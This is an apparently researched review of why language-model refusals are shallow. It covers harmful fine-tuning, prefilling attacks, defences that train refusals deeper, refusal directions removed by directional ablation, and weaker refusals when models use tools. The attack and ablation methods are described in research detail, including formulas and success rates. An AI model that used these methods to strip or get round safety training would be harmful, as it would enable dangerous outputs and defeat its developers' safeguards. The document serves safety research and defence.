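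Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiments and examined it after every few gradient steps (single updates to the weights). The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the target answers started with the highest loss and produced the largest gradients, and their probabilities moved furthest from those of the original model. A few updates are enough because fine-tuning acts most strongly on these first tokens, which are the part of the model's behaviour that has to change.

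The same measurements suggest another reason why harmless training data can weaken refusals, besides forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chat models learn to open ordinary replies with a friendly phrase, while many task datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may also disturb the refusal phrases. When the team trained the model on a summarisation dataset, 22.1% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600, so nearly all the damage happened at the start. In a related test, making smaller updates at the start of training reduced the final rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, but it made no difference when the training data was harmful.

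### Why training takes the shortcut

Refusal training does not specify how far into a response the model should still be able to refuse. When developers train on human demonstrations, the model learns to imitate people, who decline requests at once. Hardly anyone writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses to finish it, so the training data contains almost no examples of recovering from a bad start.

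Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because it scores answers that the model generates itself. If a model already opens 999 of every 1,000 answers to harmful requests with a refusal, only one answer in 1,000 gives training a chance to penalise what follows a harmful opening. Gu and colleagues add that many training methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which favours changing only a few influential tokens.

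Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason why refusal training changes mainly the first few tokens, even when the training data contains complete refusals. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability *p*, raising its score increases its log-probability at a rate of 1 − *p*. For an opening token with probability 0.05, the rate is 0.95. Once "I cannot" is in place, the next words of a refusal are easy to predict. A token with probability 0.99 has a rate of only 0.01, so the model has little left to learn from it.

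Their theorem applies when, after some position, the base model gives each next token of the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of training, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is then below C√(2ε), a bound that shrinks with ε. Here C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. The result covers both ordinary fine-tuning and a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

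The assumption holds only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probability in two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5, not close to 1. At *p* = 0.5 the learning signal is about half its maximum. The theorem explains why later tokens receive less training, but the gaps in the training data are probably also needed to explain why they change so little.

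*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues instead that early tokens receive more training because every later prediction depends on them. This would apply to training on any text, even text whose later tokens are hard to predict.

### Two remedies and their effects

If the problem is that refusal training changes mainly the first few tokens, training models to refuse at later tokens should help. Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches abruptly to a refusal. Such examples rarely arise naturally because they are incoherent. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, varying how much of the harmful answer came before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

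The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, as intended. The table gives the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI under several attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
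| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The deepened model was only slightly less useful than the original. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original. But the deepened model did best against prefilling, the attack that most resembled its new training data, and it remained highly vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues could only modify a finished model because they had no access to Meta's training data. Training a model this way from the beginning might work better.

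Their other remedy protects the opening tokens while a customer fine-tunes a model. It multiplies the usual gradient for each target token by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the token's probability under the original model, p_new is its current probability, and β sets the strength of the constraint. When training starts, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. If training makes a token ten times more likely, the weight with β = 2 falls to 2/101, or about 0.02, and learning at that token nearly stops. With β = 0.1 the weight is still about 0.89, and learning continues almost as usual. The team applied the stronger constraints to the first five tokens and a weak one to the rest.

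After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this constraint and 88.9% without it. For Gemma the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The models still learned legitimate tasks, with some loss in one case, where Llama's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. A weak constraint on every token barely helped, leaving 86.2% of answers harmful. A strong constraint on every token kept the model safe, but its accuracy in mathematics was only 2.1%.

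This is the best causal evidence for the thesis. Limiting changes to the first five tokens was enough to preserve ordinary refusals, even though the rest of the answer could change almost freely. The protection also depended on starting the training gently. When training didn't start that way, the harmful rate was 29.1%.

### Safety signals deeper in the answer

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, repeated the prefilling test with newer models and much longer harmful openings. When the first 25 tokens were supplied, refusal rates on one set of harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Shallow alignment therefore also affects models released after 2023.

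The first remedy, training a model to refuse in mid-answer, worked only partly. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version almost never refused. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless everyday instructions cut its refusals after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

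The same paper also shows that models can still refuse deep into a harmful answer, though they do so mainly where a reply begins. Chat models mark the start of each assistant reply with a few special tokens. When Zhang and colleagues inserted these tokens in the middle of a harmful answer, as though a new reply were beginning, many models refused. With no further training, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate recovered to over 95%.

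The activations at the inserted tokens were even more informative. A simple classifier trained on them detected harmful answers almost perfectly at depths of up to 2,500 tokens and flagged almost none of the harmless tasks. It did much worse when it read the latest ordinary token of the answer instead. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% of harmful answers with 100 tokens supplied. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama 2.

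Refusal training still seems to affect behaviour mainly in the first few tokens, but the model continues to represent whether the text is harmful beyond them. The classifier alone does not prove that safety training put this information there, since any model that understands a text on weapons probably represents its subject. The refusals that return without extra training are better evidence that the safety training is still in place.

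Lyu and colleagues question whether depth is the right way to describe the weakness. They inserted a short harmful passage into a refusal that was already long and proper, and models often went on to produce harmful content. They conclude that models tend to continue whatever text comes immediately before, and that training must teach them to recover at any point.

Companies that host their own models can block prefilling. In 2024, Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic let its customers write the start of Claude's answer. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, a 2026 notice from the software vendor Agno, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept this. Anthropic still tests how susceptible its models are to prefilling, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a minor regression compared with Sonnet 4.6. Anyone running an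 open-weight model can start its answer however they like.

Prefilling may also become less reliable as a test. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues) investigates whether frontier models can detect that someone else wrote part of their answer. A model that detects this may behave differently from one that began a harmful answer itself.

### Safety tokens during fine-tuning

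In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests. They looked for tokens that were more probable under the tuned version, averaged over all positions in the answer. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

They then altered the probabilities of the top 50 tokens while Qwen2.5-7B was answering. Without any change, 33.5% of harmful requests succeeded. Boosting the 50 tokens reduced this to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. With 50 random tokens instead, the rate was 35.0% when they were boosted and 34.0% when they were blocked.

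Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that safety relies on a limited set of tokens. The boosting result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that is pushed towards "cannot" at every step will refuse more. Blocking is the better test, and it raised the success rate by only eight percentage points. Most requests that failed before still failed when the model could not use any of the 50 tokens, so it must have had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

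When the team fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen model on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, the model's confidence in the safety tokens fell along with its safety score. This is a correlation, but the defence the team built on it supports a causal link. The defence keeps the model's confidence in the safety tokens close to the original model's at every position in the answer, and leaves other tokens mostly unconstrained.

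Across four models and three tasks, with up to 10% harmful data, the defence kept the success rate of harmful requests between 5.75% and 9.27% on StrongREJECT and between 13.5% and 29.5% on HarmBench. Accuracy on the intended tasks was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The results are consistent with Qi and colleagues' claim that constraining a small part of the output can preserve refusals, but they do not show that this part has to be the opening.

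### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the first tokens of the reasoning are far from the first tokens of the answer. Either could determine whether the model refuses.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer. For each of 1,946 requests, each of four open models wrote five chains of thought, and then five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied substantially less than answers from different chains, so the reasoning does affect the answer.

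How early the reasoning determined the outcome varied by model. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked 32 requests for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the reasoning from successive points. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually.

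In a larger study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found less deliberation, even in gpt-oss-20b. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using only its activations at the first token of the reasoning. Across four models, the classifier ranked a case that ended in refusal above one that ended in compliance between 84% and 95% of the time. The first word itself barely predicted the outcome. The activations became predictive near the end of the request, before the model had written anything.

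Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled new answers. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. In many chains of thought, the model seemed to weigh the request and change direction, but about 74% of these shifts came when the outcome was already almost fixed. Turning the reasoning on or off did not change the usual outcome for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it did change, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

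The two studies can be reconciled because they examined different sets of requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues traced the reasoning only for requests where it was known to make a difference, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of harmful and harmless ones. Reasoning probably matters for borderline requests and changes little for the rest. In both studies, the outcome is often settled early in the reasoning or before it starts, well before the answer's first token.

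Some poorly aligned reasoning models lose their refusal at the end of their reasoning rather than at the start. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to score how strongly a model's activations resembled those of a refusal. In these models, the score stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then fell sharply. Models with better safety training, such as Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

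Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. These models had identified the request as harmful and were on course to refuse it, but the tendency to refuse dropped just where the answer begins. The start of the answer is therefore a weak point in these models too, although the cause is how they use their reasoning.

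Newer training methods can spread the change over more of the output. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) trains models to reason about safety. The trained models' per-token divergence from the base model was high throughout responses to safety-related requests and low on general tasks. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current alignment as shallow, trains a model to assess a request before deciding. The divergence then spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

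A high divergence late in the output shows that training changed those tokens, but it doesn't show that the model will refuse there. *ShallowDefend* therefore also tested overwriting the model's decision, which made replies safer or less safe depending on the new decision, although training had also made the text that followed more resistant. The method moves the critical point away from the first few tokens, but the reply still depends heavily on one decision.

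## Evidence that refusal depends on a direction in the model's activations

A model's first output token depends on the activations it has computed by the end of the prompt, so whatever makes it refuse should be detectable there. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations stops most of its refusals, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Later work has found other directions with similar effects, and researchers still disagree about what the original one represents.

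### The refusal direction and directional ablation

Each vector in the residual stream can be pictured as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Harmful requests produce one cloud of points and harmless requests another. The refusal direction is the arrow from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful one:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

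Individual requests differ in topic, length and wording. If both sets vary in similar ways, averaging cancels most of these differences and leaves whatever separates the two sets. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions from different parts of each model, then kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests while changing the model's other behaviour little.

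Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along this direction. If r is the refusal direction rescaled to length one and x is an activation, the new activation is

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, which gives the length of x along r. For a harmless example in two dimensions, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1):

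r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along r, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, ablation removes one dimension and keeps the other 4,095. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction throughout the network so that later layers could not restore it. An equivalent edit to the model's weights makes the change permanent.

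### Removing and adding the direction

A model may represent many differences between requests that never affect its answer, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may play no role in refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the effects of removing the direction and of adding it. If removing it stops refusals, the model was relying on it. Adding it while the model processes harmless requests tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusals when the request gives no reason for one.

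"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction from their activations made them refuse far fewer, and a separate safety classifier labelled many of their answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

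Subtracting a component from a model's activations gives better evidence that the knowledge was already present than fine-tuning on harmful answers does, because fine-tuning might teach the model some of what it later writes. The subtraction adds no information about the dangerous subject, so the content of the new answers must come from the original weights and the request. However, the classifier did not measure whether those answers were correct.

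Ablation had little effect on most general abilities. The table gives scores before and after ablation for the largest model of each family on tests of academic knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
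| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model less inclined to refuse may also be less likely to challenge a false premise.

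Llama 2 was an exception to the main result. The ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test when it had its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) and 79.9% without it. For the 70B version, the rates were 4.4% and 62.9%. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the requests with its system prompt and 74.8% without it.

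Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but further tests suggested that this did not fully explain the gap. The two families may also differ in how they respond to system prompts in general. Llama 2 could still avoid most harmful answers after losing its refusal direction, so its refusals cannot depend only on that direction.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They caution that their findings may not generalise to larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

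### A neutral point other than zero

Ablation sets the component along r to zero, which assumes that zero means no tendency to refuse. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object that typical activations lie far from zero, even when a model is behaving normally. They replace the component along r with its average value on harmless requests:

x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

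Here m is the average activation on harmless requests. If m is (1, 0.5) in the earlier example, then r·m = 1, and the new activation is (0.8, −0.6) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2). Its component along r is 1, the same as for an average harmless request. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here comes from the harmless average.

The correction mattered most in a recurrent (non-transformer) network. Plain ablation made that model write nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. In Llama 3 8B, the correction also let nearly the same setting switch refusal on or off for both harmful and harmless requests. When the direction was simply added, the outcome depended more on the request.

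As in the original account, refusal depends on where an activation lies along one line, but the neutral point on that line is not zero.

### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction works, which does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradient descent instead of comparing averages, adjusting a direction until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

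The optimised directions had fewer side effects than the difference-of-means directions. Gemma 2 9B originally scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA. Its score fell to 52.8 with the difference-of-means direction removed, and to 56.7 with the optimised one removed. Across the models tested, using optimised directions reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues observed therefore probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than from the loss of refusals itself.

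Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone and build it from perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ:

cone = all sums λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

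A cone alone does not establish that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose refusal depended only on the direction halfway between two perpendicular directions. If an activation pointed along that halfway direction, ablating either of the perpendicular directions would halve the activation's component along it, which might be enough to stop a refusal. Both perpendicular directions would then appear to control refusal, even though the model had only one mechanism.

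Perpendicular directions can also affect each other, because each layer transforms the activations non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore count two directions as independent only if ablating one leaves the other's share of the activations unchanged at every layer.

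Several directions met this standard and still stopped refusals much more often than random directions did, although each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not, so the independent directions probably affect different mechanisms.

These results contradict the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, but not the finding that removing one well-chosen direction usually ends refusals, which Wollschläger and colleagues reproduced. Because they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, their search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

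### Different reasons for refusing

Besides dangerous requests, models may decline ones that are too vague, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

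Adding these directions had much the same effect. The team used a test set in which each model initially refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of each type. The other two models behaved similarly with most directions. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen 7B's refusal rates near the original 50%.

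The wording of the refusals changed with the direction used. Directions from safety categories made the models mention harm or illegality, and directions from questions that treat a model as a person made them stress that they were not human.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences. On a mixed set of requests, ablating a direction computed from a single category ended between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals and between 1% and 74% of Qwen's. Ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories together ended 81% of Gemma's refusals and 87% of Qwen's. Elsewhere, Joad and colleagues report that ablating a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left the models refusing roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with the mixed test, where most safety directions had very little effect on Gemma.

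The team looked for a common cause with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many simpler features, only a few of them active at once. They found a small core of features that recurred across the categories and a larger number specific to one subject or style of refusal. Adding any of the directions probably strengthens the shared core, while removing one category's direction leaves enough of the core intact for the model to keep refusing in other categories.

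*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) examined two of these components in Gemma 2 9B. One distinguished harmful requests from neutral ones, and the other distinguished questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its instructions. The two directions were about 75 degrees apart. Suppressing features aligned with the first reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and had no effect on refusals of questions about the model. Suppressing features aligned with the second reduced refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

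They also added the difference-of-means direction for harmful requests while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of these questions, but it used words such as "harmful" and "illegal" about four times as often (10.37 per 100 tokens, up from 2.55). Adding random directions of the same size did not have this effect. When the team strengthened the harm-related features during a harmless question about learning Spanish, the model called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

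Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the refusal direction identified by Arditi and colleagues is a mixture of components with different roles. They tested a single model family, with only 10 to 20 prompts in most tests, but their result agrees with another paper from November 2026. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports that the directions for declining harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions beyond a model's knowledge are partly shared. It also describes a comparison by Son and colleagues, in which safety refusals and refusals from lack of knowledge shared a large component and differed mainly in the late layers.

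One direction can control many refusals because they share a common component, but it does not control them all because they also have separate components. How much a direction controls also depends on how researchers construct it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly says that intervening on a refusal direction can strongly change behaviour, but that researchers construct and interpret such directions differently across models and experiments.

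### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that models refused with harmless ones that models answered, so their direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two using harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused.

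One study examined the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the models later answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that mark the end of the request, they resembled those for harmless requests that the models answered. The activations at the first point therefore appear to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse.

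Zhao and colleagues computed a direction from each of the two positions. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test could not show whether the directions had different roles.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No", although the same direction makes a model refuse when asked for the recipe. The harmfulness direction thus changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction acted more directly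 on its response.

A reader commenting on the team's summary of the paper objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, and that the result might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction seems to work in a shallow way, by producing tokens that mean refusal in context.

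Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions vary less between categories of risk than harmfulness directions do. If fine-tuning mainly changes this shared refusal signal, that would help explain why training a model to answer questions on a few topics ends its refusals on many others. Fine-tuning that reversed the models' refusals left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged, which is consistent with the classifier results of Tian and colleagues.

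These findings contradict the common assumption that the refusal direction measures how harmful a model considers a request. They are consistent with the paper by Arditi and colleagues, which left open what the direction represents.

Studies differ on how separate the harm and refusal directions are. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations accompanying a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The harm signal was strongest in the middle of the network, while the change linked to refusal grew steadily towards the end. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity between the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B varied considerably with depth, and that they were furthest apart in the late layers.

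### Refusal when a model can use tools

The original experiments tested models in conversation. Many models now also use tools, for example to query a database or modify a file. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests with and without tools. Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the models were given tools and told to carry out the action. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% with tools.

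Telling a model that it was an agent had little consistent effect on how often it refused. Making the relevant tools visible reduced refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions still asked for a reply in ordinary prose. Explicitly telling the models to use the tools reduced refusals further.

The models still recognised harm when they had tools. A harm direction computed from conversations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time. But at the same reading along this direction, models with tools were much less likely to refuse, so in effect a request needed a stronger harm signal to trigger a refusal. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were between 43 and 98 percentage points lower with tools.

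The models also used partly different components in conversation and tool use. Harm directions from the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. In seven of the models, Rodríguez and colleagues suppressed the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting relative to the other, which weakened the signal more in that setting. The eighth, gpt-oss-20b, routes each token through only part of its network, which complicates such tests. In another test, weaker ablation stopped refusals when the model had tools, although the team considers this result only suggestive.

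Part of the behavioural gap could come from how compliance was measured. Rodríguez and colleagues used a language-model judge to count compliance in conversation, but with tools they checked whether the model had called the relevant function. The drop that occurred when tools were merely made visible also depends on this change of measure. But the finding that internal harm signals differ between conversation and tool use does not depend on either measure.

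This work extends the original account more than it contradicts it, because Arditi and colleagues never claimed that their account covered tool use. A refusal direction computed from conversations may describe an agent's refusals less completely.

Rodríguez and colleagues found less separation between harm and refusal than Zhao and colleagues did. Where they could compute both a harm direction and a refusal direction, the two were closely aligned, with similarities of 76% to 97% of the highest value that noise in the estimates allowed. They measured both just before the first output token, while Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness earlier, at the end of the user's request. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found the two directions nearly perpendicular at every layer of its model. How separate they are seems to depend on the model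 and on how researchers define each direction.

### How the direction relates to the first tokens

If the refusal direction in a model's activations mainly determined how an answer begins, it would fit with the claim that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the model's output. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the direction does work this way. They found the refusal signal at the last position before the answer, and the signal seemed to act by producing particular tokens.

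In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) measured the effect on the first token. Their models combine a language model with a speech-processing component. For each harmful spoken request, they calculated a refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for words that begin a refusal with its scores for words that begin a compliant answer. A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing.

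In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at one layer reduced the average first-token margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Restoring only each request's original component along the direction, which is a single number, reversed 95% of that drop.

Reducing the margin did not always change the answer. Removing the direction reduced the margin by between 5.6 and 7.7 in four models, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers was 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and zero in DeSTA. The starting margins may explain these differences. Ultravox began at 13.12 and DeSTA at 8.18, so reductions of 7.69 and 6.03 would leave both still favouring refusal, while the margins of the other two would fall below zero. This comparison is only suggestive because Foo and Lee took some of these measurements in separate runs. They also removed the direction at just one layer, a weaker intervention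 than Arditi and colleagues used.

Some of the effect may come from wording rather than harm. A difference of means captures every systematic difference between two sets of requests, and here the harmful requests were phrased as natural commands while the harmless ones followed templates. When Foo and Lee recalculated the direction using naturally worded harmless requests, the reduction in Qwen2.5-Omni's margin shrank from 7.10 to 1.79.

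Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes a reason why changes to the first token would create a single direction. In a transformer, each possible output token has its own vector, and the token's score rises as the final activation moves towards that vector. For a training example whose target answer begins with token t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation is

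gradient = Σ p(v) w_v − w_t

Here w_v is the vector for token v, p(v) is the probability the model gives that token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Training steps go in the opposite direction to the gradient, so they tend to push the activation towards w_t. Examples about fraud, malware and weapons all push towards the same vector if every refusal in the training data begins with "I", but they push in more directions if refusals begin in many ways.

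Labunets measures this spread with stable rank. For the first tokens of the training refusals, stable rank equals 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, 2 if the most common token starts half of them, and 4 if four tokens each start a quarter of them.

Labunets tested the idea on a one-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. Training on the first token of refusals changed the model's activations in a way that partly matched its refusal direction. More varied openings went with a higher stable rank and made refusals harder to remove by ablation. The evidence so far comes from this one small model, but if larger models behave the same way, beginning refusals with a stock phrase would help explain why the change is concentrated at the start of the answer and occupies so few directions.

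Zhang and colleagues showed that models often refuse when the tokens that mark a new reply are inserted in the middle of an answer. They also traced several refusal-related features in Gemma 2 during one harmful answer. The features were almost inactive while the model continued the answer and became strongly active at the inserted tokens. A model may therefore remain able to refuse throughout an answer but use that ability mainly where a reply begins.

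Writing the start of a harmful answer for the model gets past the opening of the response without altering the model, while directional ablation, as Arditi and colleagues used it, affects every token. The success of ablation therefore does not establish that the first token alone determines the rest of the response.

Both patterns may also depend on how a developer trains the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse by imitating example answers, by imitating answers that first reason about safety, or by learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the refusal directions from the first and third methods resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts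 peaked in a band of layers after the first and third methods, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

Spreading the signal over more layers did not reliably produce the safest behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama on StrongREJECT requests, some disguised to get past refusals. Of these requests, 34.3% succeeded after simple imitation, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after training on preferences.

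## How much knowledge returns when refusals are removed

Few of the experiments on fine-tuning and ablation checked whether the models' new answers were correct. To find out how much dangerous knowledge becomes usable, researchers have to measure what a model knows and how often it answers, before and after removing refusals.

### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from FAR.AI, defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, actionable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between a released model and the same model without its safeguards.

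The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to both versions and compare the replies with answers from experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore estimate the capability from two separate measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

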